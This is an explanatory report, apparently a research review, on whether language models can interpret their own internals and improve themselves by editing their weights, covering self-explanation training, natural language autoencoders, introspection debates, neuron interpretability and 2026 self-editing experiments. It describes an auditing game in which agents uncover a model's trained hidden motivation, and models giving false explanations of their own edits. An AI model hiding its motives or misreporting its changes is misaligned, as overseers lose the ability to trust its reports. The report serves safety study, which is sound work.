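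Without training, Qwen3-8B got 5% of the swaps and 9% of the hint questions exactly right. Its answers reported that a hint had affected it 8.6% of the time, although the researchers had chosen the hints so that about half of them did. Tens of thousands of training examples, a small number for a language model, were enough to produce most of the ability. A developer using self-interpretation as a warning sign would have missed this ability by only asking the model questions without this training.

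The explanations were still rough, with an explanation score of only 0.50 on whole activations, and the models were far smaller than the best ones in use. The training also depended on answers from outside tools, so the explainer could only learn to answer the kinds of questions researchers already had a way to answer. It did slightly outscore the Neuronpedia labels it had learned from, 0.45 to 0.43, because some of the labels were poor and it seems to have averaged out their errors.

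### Turning an activation into words and back

Natural language autoencoders, the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, do not need known answers about what an activation contains, which nobody can look up. They rely on something easy to check, which is whether a description of the activation holds enough information to rebuild it. The method uses three copies of the model. The target stays frozen and reads ordinary text while the researchers record its activations at one layer, somewhere past the middle of the network. The verbalizer puts an activation into words, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from those words. The reconstructor stops after the same layer, and a final trained step converts its activation at the last word of the description into a guess at the original.

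The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, since the right answer is known. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours those that led to the closest reconstructions. A penalty discourages it from drifting from normal language into a private code.

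To calculate the reconstruction score, the researchers divide the reconstruction's squared error by the squared error from always guessing the average activation, then subtract the result from 1. If the reconstruction has an error of 0.15 and guessing the average gives an error of 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Training on Claude's summaries alone brought the score to 0.3 or 0.4, and joint training roughly doubled it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the score grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much training as the last.

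The false details in the descriptions can be specific. For the carrot couplet, the verbalizer quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the text. For a passage about a royal dynasty, it may name a king the passage never mentions. A wrong name probably earns almost as much reward as the right one if the name of any king from the dynasty lets the reconstructor produce roughly the right output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true when it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

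A reader can catch a false claim about the text by checking it against the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, points out that claims about the model's reasoning could also be false, and these are much harder to check. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes and try to confirm them another way.

For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English, well before it wrote anything in the other language. One of the prompts mentioned vodka, which might have explained the Russian, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed it to champagne. They eventually found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts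 into English but not the answers. The descriptions supplied a good hypothesis, and people confirmed it by changing the prompt and searching the data.

The amount of compute required is another limit. Training requires reinforcement learning on two copies of a language model, and the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens (words or word pieces) for every activation. At 300 tokens per activation, describing a single layer's activations for a 1,000-token text would take 300,000 tokens of output. Anthropic considers this impractical for reading whole transcripts or monitoring a model throughout its training.

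The more important limit for self-improvement is that the descriptions cover only the information present at one layer at one moment. Knowing that Claude represents "rabbit" at the end of a line doesn't show which components produced that representation, or which weights to change to improve the rhyme.

### Privileged access, or just a shared code?

The results of Li and colleagues look like good evidence that models have privileged access to themselves. Similar evidence comes from the explanations models give for their answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answers. A second model, the predictor, then guessed what the original model would say about a patient who differed in only one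 or two details, both before and after seeing the explanation.

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some self-knowledge that outsiders lack.

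That self-knowledge is patchy. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor guessed wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, its answer was to swerve. The best models gave fewer misleading explanations than the smallest ones. Among the commercial models, however, size had no clear relationship to explanation quality, so self-explanation doesn't simply improve with general capability.

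A model may explain its own internals better than another model can, without observing itself, because it already uses the representations being explained. Suppose one model represents "rabbit" by the direction (1, 0), while another represents "carrot" by (1, 0) and "rabbit" by (0, 1). If a researcher inserts (1, 0) into a copy of the first model, its later layers already treat that direction as "rabbit", because they learned to do so in ordinary training. The second model will treat it as "carrot" until it learns to translate the first model's directions into its own.

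The table fits this account well. Llama-3-8B, a different model from the target, described the target's features just as well as the target did. Li and colleagues found that explainers did better when their activations were more similar to the target's. They also tried first training a translation between the 70-billion-weight Llama's activations and the target's, using ordinary text. The Llama's match with the labels then rose from 64 to 74, almost as high as the target's own 76. On whole activations, its explanation score rose from 0.13 to 0.34, still well short of 0.50. The remaining gap might reflect some further advantage, or the translation may have been too simple, since it was only linear.

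A shared code can't explain the results on the hint task, because the explainer receives only text. But a copy of Qwen3-8B can easily find out how Qwen3-8B would answer a question without the hint by answering it itself. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise this possibility about an earlier experiment, in which models learned to predict their own behaviour better than other models could. They accept that a model simulating itself has privileged access, but they don't count this as introspection, because running a process is different from having information about it. Anyone with a copy of the weights could also run the model on the question, and would get the answer more reliably.

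Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection. A model's report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone, and the model must represent something about those states, such as "my answer was a guess". They then re-examined several experiments that appeared to show introspection.

In one experiment, researchers sorted short descriptions of actions into two groups according to a model's activations, for example by whether the activations resembled those for unethical actions. They showed the model labelled examples and asked it to label new ones. It did well and seemed to be sensing its own activations, but it could also have relied on the words, since "I told my baby I hated her" is easy to recognise as unethical from the text. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels before choosing which aspect of the activations to use, the groups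 no longer matched anything obvious in the text, and the model did little better than if it had always chosen the larger group. For the groups that the original researchers had based on the main pattern of variation in the activations, a simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the model.

In another experiment, researchers asked models whether they relied more on what they had learned in training or on a false statement in the prompt, such as one placing the French capital in Rome. A classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome", before the network had processed them, correctly sorted 50% of one set of cases into three groups. Llama-3-70B sorted 46% correctly when judging itself. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the classifier scored 57% and the model scored 48%.

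Lindsey's experiments with injected thoughts are harder to dismiss, since nothing in the text reveals the thought. Singh and colleagues agree that these experiments require privileged access, but object that a model might notice only that something is odd. To test this, they added a "gaslight" condition, in which they used the prompt to push the model towards a concept but didn't edit its activations directly. Four open models often reported an injection even when instructed to tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, which might do better.

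They argue that even perfect detection wouldn't show that a model monitors itself in any interesting sense. A program without such self-monitoring could be just as accurate by printing "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew unusually large.

This last point matters for theories of mind but much less for self-improvement. An agent repairing one of its circuits needs correct information about the circuit, and a crude detector that fires at the right time is as useful as a sophisticated inner sense. Song and colleagues proposed a more relevant standard in 2025, which counts a process as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about a model's internal states than an outsider could get with equal or less computation.

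A model can appear to know its own sampling temperature and still fail that standard. After writing a wild, disjointed paragraph, it can reasonably guess that its temperature is high, but anyone else can make the same guess by reading the paragraph. Barez and colleagues reported that models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted other models' temperatures.

The evidence for privileged access is mixed by Song and colleagues' standard. The fine-tuned Llama was a better and more efficient explainer than an unrelated model, but no better than a closely related one. If that pattern holds for larger models, a developer couldn't keep AI systems from learning about a model's internals just by forbidding the model to study itself, because a closely related model could study them instead.

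### Agents that do the whole investigation

Describing a feature or an activation is only one step in understanding a network. OpenAI said in 2023 that it ultimately wanted models to form, test and revise hypotheses, as a human interpretability researcher does.

In the auditing experiment with natural language autoencoders, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with one hidden motivation that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. Agents then had to find the motivation. According to Anthropic, agents that could use the autoencoder's verbalizer but not the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without the verbalizer, agents succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

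The tool made a large difference, but the agents still failed in at least 85% of attempts, on a problem that people had designed to have a single answer. They also didn't need to work out the circuit behind the hidden motivation to find it, whereas an agent that planned to edit the model would need to do so.

Agents' skill at finding circuits is hard to measure because nobody knows the right answer for most trained networks. Researchers can instead test agents on networks whose circuits are already known. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so an examiner can compare an agent's account with the program. The addition network that Nanda and colleagues analysed could also work, provided the agent hadn't read about it. Success on such networks would be encouraging but not conclusive, since a compiled network is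 much tidier than one that learned from text.

When nobody knows the circuit, an examiner has to judge the quality of the investigation instead. MechEvalAgent, an automated reviewer of interpretability research from 2026, does this by examining the code and data along with the written report. It checks whether the experiments are coherent, the results can be reproduced, and the findings hold beyond the cases first studied.

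Such checks matter because agents inherit the weaknesses of the tools they use. An agent that stops at a high explanation score may have found a neuron that plays no part in the behaviour, as happened with many of GPT-4's explanations. An agent that trusts every detail from a verbalizer will waste time on invented ones, such as kings who were never in the text. It can protect itself by intervening on the network, but an intervention can also produce the expected result for the wrong reason. If an agent deletes a neuron and the rhyme disappears, the neuron may have carried the rhyme, or deleting it may have disrupted the line in general. Ruling out the second possibility takes more experiments, such as deleting other neurons of similar strength.

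### The return to single neurons

For several years after OpenAI's experiment, many researchers thought superposition made single neurons the wrong thing to explain, and they preferred sparse autoencoders. In 2026, opinion began to shift back toward single neurons.

A description of a model's computation is sparse if a small number of components accounts for most of the computation. Sparse autoencoders are designed to find features that provide such descriptions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the model's own neurons provide equally sparse ones. They used this result to build an automated method for tracing circuits directly through the neurons, without first training an autoencoder.

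Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata helped create the OpenAI method and co-wrote a well-known 2020 paper on neurons that seemed to mix unrelated concepts. The paper's most famous example was an image-recognition neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes suppress it. Cammarata later clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

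The essay, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *I Can See Everything*, explains most such mixtures by what Cammarata calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to respond to things related to what it first detected, and then to things related to those. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last steps would think the neuron combined two unrelated things. Another neuron responded to "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The addresses contained words beginning with "pr" once decoded, and so did the Bengali once translated.

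To estimate how common this is, Cammarata audited the neurons of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion weights, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of weights.

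Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 the OpenAI project interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Using current AI tools, Cammarata now estimates from a random sample of 500 that about 70% of the model's neurons have one main meaning. Sampling error would be about four percentage points either way.

The sample is large enough, but the two figures measure different things. In 2023 a neuron counted as interpreted if a written explanation predicted its activations well, while in 2026 it counted if its activations seemed to have one main meaning, with some offshoots allowed. Mowshowitz makes this point, and concludes that the work is an important advance that some people greatly oversold. A neuron that mainly detects "diy", for example, could easily pass the new test and fail the old one, because that explanation may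 predict its weaker activations badly.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda calls it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might have a quite different role when active alongside a neuron for socks. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit preliminary, and has promised a technical paper.

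Anthropic's researchers found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still have several meanings across all possible texts, as long as the context usually makes clear which one applies.

If these findings hold up, they weaken the objection that superposition would prevent a model from improving itself neuron by neuron. Readable neurons would also be convenient targets for an agent that finds a mistake in a neuron's behaviour, because each neuron has its own weights, which determine when it activates and what it adds to the network. A feature from a sparse autoencoder is a direction across many components, so it is harder to trace to particular weights.

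But most of this reading was not self-interpretation either, since a person with AI tools studied Qwen3-32B and GPT-2 XL. The LessWrong reader who in 2023 saw "recursive self-improvement territory" ahead had imagined a frontier model analysing all of its own neurons with scores above 0.5. OpenAI, Li and colleagues, and Cammarata each did only part of this. OpenAI scored every neuron in GPT-2, but used GPT-4 as the explainer. Li and colleagues had a model explain itself, but the model was small and they tested features rather than neurons. Cammarata studied very large models, but estimated the share of neurons with one main job instead of scoring explanations.

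A leading developer could afford to have a model explain each of its own neurons and to score the explanations. If the model had five million neurons, and explaining and simulating each one meant reading and writing 20,000 word pieces, the total would be 100 billion word pieces. At ten dollars per million, that would cost a million dollars. The scores would show how many neurons the model could describe one at a time, but they wouldn't address Nanda's worry about neurons in combination.

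## Can a model improve itself by editing its own weights?

In November 2026, three research groups let open language models change their own weights without further training. All three found that the edited models solved more unseen mathematics problems. These experiments are the most direct test so far of the argument that a model that understands its own parts could improve itself. The argument holds only if the gains come from the model's understanding of its weights, since trying many changes and keeping the ones that help requires no self-knowledge. The process counts as recursive only if it also makes the model better at the next edit.

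### What a weight edit does

Much of a network's work consists of multiplying a list of activations, x, by a matrix of weights, W. One of the simplest ways to edit the matrix is a rank-one change:

W' = W + a·u·vᵀ

Here u and v are lists of numbers and a is a single number. The edited matrix turns an input x into Wx + a(v·x)u. The dot product v·x measures how strongly the pattern v is present in the input. The edit adds u to the output in proportion to v·x, scaled by a.

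Suppose W is the 2×2 identity matrix, which leaves every input unchanged, and let a = 0.5, u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The edited matrix has rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1). The input (0, 1) matches v, so its output becomes (0.5, 1). The input (1, 0) has no component along v, so its output is still (1, 0). If the first number stood for "rabbit" and the second for "end of line", the edit would add a little "rabbit" at the end of every line and change nothing elsewhere.

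A matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns contains 25 million weights, but 10,001 numbers are enough to describe a rank-one change to all of them. Larger edits add several rank-one changes together, and an edit's rank is the smallest number of these changes needed to produce it.

An editor can also weaken a direction in the matrix's output with another rank-one change, W' = W − α·u·uᵀ·W, where u is the unit vector in that direction. With u = (1, 0) and α = 0.05, an output of (3, 4) becomes (2.85, 4). Setting α to 1 removes the direction, and a larger value reverses it.

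The hard part is choosing the matrix and the directions. Self-interpretation could help, for example if a model found a direction that separates its failed answers from its successful ones.

### A frontier model repairs a small one

The three experiments followed a blog post of 2 November 2026 by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT, who called the direct reading and writing of weights "weight-space programming". They gave GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable models, the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model with 0.8 billion weights. Astra had to make the small model better at mathematics without training it. Astra could analyse the weights in Python and run the small model on practice problems.

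According to a Russian news report, *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), Astra found that the small model kept repeating parts of its reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 93% of its answers hit the 32,768-token limit. Astra traced the repetition to one direction in layers 15 and 19 and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The share of answers hitting the limit fell to 33.1%, and the score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

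The edit repaired a fault but added no mathematical knowledge. Astra could not significantly improve another small model, Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeated itself. That model's mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single source that a local change could remove. Oxford researcher Fazl Barez says in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* that Astra could probably edit a model this way only because its training had included earlier experiments in which people did the same thing.

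Broader tests also suggest that the Qwen repair was a favourable case. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested language models on 42 tasks that involved reading, fixing or writing weights. Frontier agents could read small networks and write working control programs directly as weights, but they could not yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a hard one.

### Three experiments in self-editing

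*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that edits itself, which Takehi's group had named as a next step. The model, Qwen3.5-27B, has 27 billion weights. It received its graded answers to practice problems and a Python session in which it could read its weights and write new values into a copy. The session blocked gradients and every other form of training.

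The model could run the copy up to 20 times to record activations or to compare the edited and unedited versions on the same problems. It could change most of the weights, but not those that turn words into activations or activations back into words. It could not multiply a whole matrix by one number, which would have acted like a change in sampling temperature. At the end, the researchers' software tested the edit on 256 problems that the model could not see, and the model decided whether to submit the edit.

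Fan and colleagues ran eight such sessions. The model withdrew in five and submitted an edit in the other three. The researchers tested those edits on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each. The original model got 57.2% right, and the edits raised this by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 percentage points. The smallest gain could easily be chance. An earlier version of the experiment, which lacked the test before submission, produced a gain of 1.1 points.

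In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) started with Qwen3.8-27B and had each edited model write the next edit. In every generation, the current model answered 500 new problems four times each. It then studied the answers in eight separate sessions and wrote one edit in each. The model could read its full reasoning, compare its activations on right and wrong answers, and use ready-made functions for building rank-one changes. Each edit was limited to rank 64 in any matrix and to a tenth of that matrix's size.

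The researchers' software scored the eight edits on a fixed set of 500 hidden problems and merged the best one into the weights if it improved the score. Over five generations, accuracy on these problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%. On 500 other problems, which were not used to choose edits, it rose from 76.30% to 77.75%.

In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model that Astra had repaired. A model this small doesn't reliably follow output formats, so the researchers had it fill in a fixed form. It picked one or two groups of weights from a list, read their averages, some sample values and other statistics, and chose an operation, such as multiplying a block of weights by a number. The software kept an edit if the model then solved more practice questions across two batches without doing worse on either. The edited model then proposed the next change.

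Ling and colleagues ran many such searches and tested the three best from each setting. The best scores rose from 11.8% to 62.2% on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, and from 7.0% to 32.2% on MATH-500. They also picked some searches in advance and tested them regardless of outcome, to see what an ordinary search achieves. Those that started from the original model gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500.

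| | Fan and colleagues | Zhang and Li | Ling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.5-0.8B |
| Who decides which edits to keep | The model, after a test on 256 hidden problems | Software, which picks the best of eight on 500 hidden problems | Software, which compares scores on two practice batches |
| Who writes the next edit | The original model | The edited model | The edited model |
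| Best result on unseen problems | 57.2% to 63.8% | 76.30% to 77.75% | 11.8% to 62.2% (GSM8K); 7.0% to 32.2% (MATH-500) |
| Comparison with random edits | None reported | None reported | Yes |
| Comparison with fine-tuning | None reported | None reported | None reported |

### What the edits repaired

Much of the improvement came from the edited models finishing more of their answers. Fan and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model was still reasoning at 16,384 tokens, which happened in 33.6% of the original model's answers. The best edit cut this to 26.1%, a drop of 7.5 points, and raised accuracy by 6.6 points. Only 5.6% of the original model's answers reached the limit while repeating the same text. In many of the other unfinished answers, the model was probably still making progress, so a higher limit might have made some of them correct without any edit.

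The small model had the same problem, but much worse. It failed to finish about 90% of questions even with 32,768 tokens, and almost all the answers that edits corrected were ones the original model had never finished. Ling and colleagues point out that any change that breaks the repetition can raise accuracy sharply. This helps explain how changing just 16 weights could raise one model's score on MATH-500 to 24.2%.

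Zhang and Li don't report how much of their gain came from finishing more answers. The share of test problems their model solved at least once in four attempts rose from 82.6% to 84.8%, an increase of 11 problems out of 500. The model may have gained new ability, or it may only have finished some answers that it used to leave incomplete.

### Did the models understand their edits?

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an editor may find a successful edit by search, without understanding the network. The small model in *Self-WSP* is an example. In the proposal that took it to 61.0% on GSM8K, it chose the first layer and read the first two groups of weights on the list. The second group contained 16 numbers that set how quickly parts of the layer forget earlier text, and their average was −1.979. The model multiplied some of the first group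 by −1.979 and added the same number to every weight in the second.

The model's explanation was that the weights had been multiplied by this number by mistake, and that the edit would undo the error. But the edit multiplied by the number again, when undoing the error would have required dividing by it. The edit still raised the number of correct answers on two practice batches of 128 questions from 12 and 20 to 78 and 87. Another successful model's explanation for its edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", copied from an answer to a practice question.

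The order of the list also affected where the model made its edits. The first layer received 62% of the valid edits when it was listed first, but only 2.9% when the list was in random order. Of the model's 11,580 proposals, 69% were invalid, and the software kept only 12% of the rest, or about 430 edits. The process therefore relied heavily on the software's tests to filter the model's proposals.

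To measure the model's contribution, Ling and colleagues replaced it with a program that proposed random edits, and kept the same selection rule. On GSM8K, the best result was 32.8% for random search and 31.9% for self-editing with the shuffled list. On MATH-500, self-editing reached 17.3%, while random search found no improvement with the same number of edits and reached 13.6% with about 70% more. The model's proposals were thus somewhat better than random ones on MATH-500, the harder test. They didn't run random search with the ordered list, which self-editing had used to produce the 61.0% model. A random search that concentrated on the first few groups of weights might have found something similar.

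The 27B model in Fan and colleagues' experiment was far more systematic. In the session that led to the 1.1-point gain, it found that 96% of its finished answers were correct, so it looked for what kept it from finishing. It compared its activations on finished and unfinished answers, which differed most in the late layers, but most of its edits there hurt performance. It then tried layer 8, where the difference was much smaller, and weakened the direction between the two kinds of answer by 5%. All three of its tests favoured this edit.

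The model had measured the direction, but the measurement had pointed to the wrong layers, and the model found a better layer by trial and error. In other sessions, it found improvements elsewhere. The 4.0-point edit reversed the last layer's output along one direction by subtracting five times that output. The 6.6-point edit raised a setting in all 48 of the model's linear-attention layers, which keep a running summary of the text and gradually forget older material. Several different edits could evidently fix part of the failure, so an edit that helps is weak evidence that the model has found the cause.

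The model's explanation for the 6.6-point edit was that faster forgetting would stop its reasoning from getting stuck. This is plausible, but Fan and colleagues report no test of it, such as an equal change in the opposite direction. The small model's successful edit slowed forgetting instead. It added −1.979 to 16 logarithms of forgetting rates, which cut the rates to about a seventh (e^−1.979 ≈ 0.14). The two models are different, so each change may have been right for its own model, but it is also possible that many disturbances to this mechanism can break a loop.

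Zhang and Li supplied part of the idea in their prompt, which suggested that the model compare its activations on right and wrong answers and remove the difference from a layer's output. Picking the best of eight edits may also have inflated the gains on the hidden problems. Each score on those problems is based on 2,000 answers, so the third generation's gain of 0.10 points was just two more correct answers. If chance alone gave each edit's score a standard deviation of half a point, the best of eight edits that do nothing would appear to gain about 0.7 points on average. Only the first generation gained more than that.

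The separate test problems avoid this bias. The improvement on them was 29 more correct answers out of 2,000, and Zhang and Li give no margin of error for it. Without a comparison with random edits under the same limits, we cannot tell how much of the improvement depended on what the model learned about itself.

### Evidence of correct diagnosis

In another experiment, Fan and colleagues created the fault themselves, so they knew the right diagnosis. They took a copy of the 27B model and replaced eight rows of one matrix, in layer 30 of 64, with random numbers 200 times as large as the normal spread of its weights. The damaged copy solved none of 200 test problems. They then had the undamaged model try to repair the copy, telling it only that some of the values were corrupt.

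After several failed attempts, the model compared the largest and median weights in each of many matrices. The largest weight was 1,397 times the median in the damaged matrix and at most about 162 times the median in the others. The model identified the damaged matrix and capped its weights at 15 times the median. It treated the damage as widespread and did the same to 19 other matrices. The copy's score rose to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model.

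The researchers then tested the two parts of the repair separately. Changing only the damaged matrix brought the score to 55.0%. With only the other 19 changes, the copy solved one problem out of 200. The model had therefore located the fault correctly but misjudged how far it extended, which lowered the copy's score by 22 points. The repair also worked on tasks the model had not used to develop it. On six sets of problems with images, the copy's score rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

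This is the best evidence in the three papers that a model can correctly diagnose a copy of itself. It still falls short of understanding a circuit, because the damaged weights were extreme outliers that the model could find without knowing what the matrix computes. Weaker noise, at 60 times the normal spread, had hardly affected the model's answers, so the researchers used a stronger fault, which was also easier to see in the weights.

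Smaller models nevertheless failed at the same task. The 9-billion-weight model printed a statistic in which the damaged matrix stood out by a factor of eight, but did not mention the difference. The smaller models also failed to improve their undamaged weights. The 4-billion-weight model withdrew its edits after they ruined its performance on every test, and the 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the larger model's advantage came from the experiments around the edit rather than the edit itself. That fits the view that self-interpretation and self-improvement both depend on general research skill.

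Stronger editors show more signs of understanding, though so far only when they edit other models. Ling and colleagues retested two of Astra's repairs to the small Qwen model. The simpler one, which set part of a matrix to zero, scored 22.0% on GSM8K and 13.8% on MATH-500. The best of several hundred random edits did about as well, at 22.3% and 14.0%. Astra's other repair, which removed a direction it had calculated from the small model's activations, scored 66.9% and 49.5%, so looking inside the network seems to have made a large difference in that case.

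*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) examines the edits that four frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI made to the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each frontier model tried to make Qwen perform a simple task, such as giving the opposite of a word, without examples in its prompt. The frontier models each received 16 examples and could run Qwen up to 50 times.

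Earlier research found that examples in a prompt shift a model's activations in nearly the same direction whatever the next question is. In 89 of the 138 runs that Skianis and Likas annotated, the editor's main strategy was to write this shift into the weights, usually after naming and measuring it. The edits often resembled the rank-one change described above. One list of weights detects the format of the prompt, and another adds the shift when the detector responds.

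Skianis and Likas checked this reading by keeping only the part of each edit that they could interpret and deleting the rest. The edited model was just as accurate in 37 of 47 cases, but in 28 of those the whole edit was interpretable, so nothing was deleted. A fixed script that wrote the same kind of edit nearly matched the frontier models on opposites and capital cities but failed at translation and arithmetic, where the frontier models adapted the method. In these runs, the frontier models could evidently predict what their edits would do, but they were applying a mechanism that people had already discovered to a model with only half a billion weights.

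### How the gains compare with fine-tuning

Direct editing would matter more for self-improvement if it could do something that ordinary training can't, or do the same thing with less compute. Each of Fan and colleagues' most successful sessions took a few hours on a single graphics processor. To judge whether that time was well spent, one would need to fine-tune the same model on the same practice problems for equally long.

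Skianis and Likas compared edits by their frontier editors with fine-tuning. Averaged over six tasks, the small model scored 88.5% after edits by Claude Fable 5.1 and 90.4% after edits by Claude Opus 5.5. After four kinds of fine-tuning on the same 16 examples, it scored between 86.5% and 88.2%. None of the differences was statistically reliable. The Fable edits typically changed about 8,500 weights, while full fine-tuning changed all 494 million.

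The comparison favours the editors in two ways. It leaves out their unfinished runs, and if those count, Opus falls to 80.5%. The editors also already knew the tasks and wrote extra examples. When they had only the 16 supplied examples, Gemini 4 Argon roughly kept up with fine-tuning, at 85.8%, but GPT-6 Astra fell behind, at 81.0%.

The edits were also fragile. When Skianis and Likas reworded the prompt as a question and answer, models edited by Fable scored 13%, while models given a rank-one change by fine-tuning scored 48%. In a separate condition, they told the editor in advance that the edit would be scored on four wordings. Average accuracy across those wordings rose from 32% to 78%, but accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%, and the typical edit grew to almost nine million weights.

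Even the near tie comes from a setting with only 16 examples. Developers usually fine-tune on far more data, and gradient descent can use all of it. These results therefore show that direct editing can compete when data is scarce and the task is simple, but not that it could replace the training that makes frontier models capable.

### Did the edited models become better editors?

Fan and colleagues' experiment can't show whether editing made the model a better editor, because every session started from the original weights. The gains do not build on one another, as The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) points out. The same unedited model wrote all three submitted edits, so the steady rise in accuracy across sessions, which Fan and colleagues emphasise, could be chance. Three different gains in random order have a one in six chance of increasing each time.

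In Zhang and Li's experiment, each edited model became the next editor. The gains on the hidden problems were 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.00 points. Zhang and Li take the fourth gain as a sign that the edited model was still an effective editor. That is fair, but the gain doesn't show that the editors were improving. The overall decline doesn't prove that they got worse either, since the first editor may have found the easiest repairs. To separate editing ability from the difficulty of the remaining repairs, the original model would have to edit a later version, so that its gain could be compared with the gain from that version editing itself.

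Ling and colleagues ran a comparison close to this. In some searches, the original model proposed every edit, and only the copy that solved the problems changed. On average, this frozen editor did about as well as one that changed along with the copy. Extra rounds of editing produced better models in the luckiest searches, but the searches chosen in advance mostly stalled. On MATH-500, one of these gained three points over its last eight rounds, one ended where it had started, and one fell from 28.4% to 23.4%. Ling and colleagues conclude that the model did not become a better editor.

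One reason may be that the small model solved problems with its thinking mode on but proposed edits with it off. Its best edits stopped it from getting stuck in long reasoning, so they were of little use for proposing further edits, which it did without long reasoning. The 27B models reasoned at length while they edited, so an edit that helps them reach conclusions could in principle also help them propose the next one.

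A recursive effect would be hard to detect at the present scale. Zhang and Li's first edit raised mathematics accuracy by 1.20 points from 73.95%, an increase of about 1.6%. If a model's skill at editing grows in proportion to that accuracy, the second edit would be about 1.6% more effective as a result, which adds about 0.02 points to a gain of 1.20. That is less than the 0.05 points for a single answer out of 2,000. The experiments therefore can't rule out a small recursive effect, but one large enough to sustain itself should have been easier to see. They were also unlikely to produce such an effect, because all three kept edits that improved mathematics scores and none tested whether an edit would help the model write the next one.

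## Has understanding networks from the inside made them more capable?

The experiments with self-editing models are only weeks old, but people have studied the insides of neural networks for years. If that research had often produced more capable models, a model that could do the same research on itself would be a serious worry. Self-interpretation is weaker evidence of danger if skilled people with full access to the weights have rarely used such research to improve a model. The best-known success began with a small circuit called an induction head.

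### What induction heads do

Suppose a model has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and has to predict the next word. "Sat" is a good guess, because it followed "cat" last time. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes a circuit that makes this guess with two attention heads in different layers. The first head copies information from each word to the word after it, so the position of "sat" now records that the previous word was "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", the other head, called the induction head, finds the position with that record and makes the word there, "sat", more likely as the next word.

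The rule works for any pair of words, even one that never occurred in training. If "blip dorn" appears earlier in a text, a second "blip" makes "dorn" more likely to come next.

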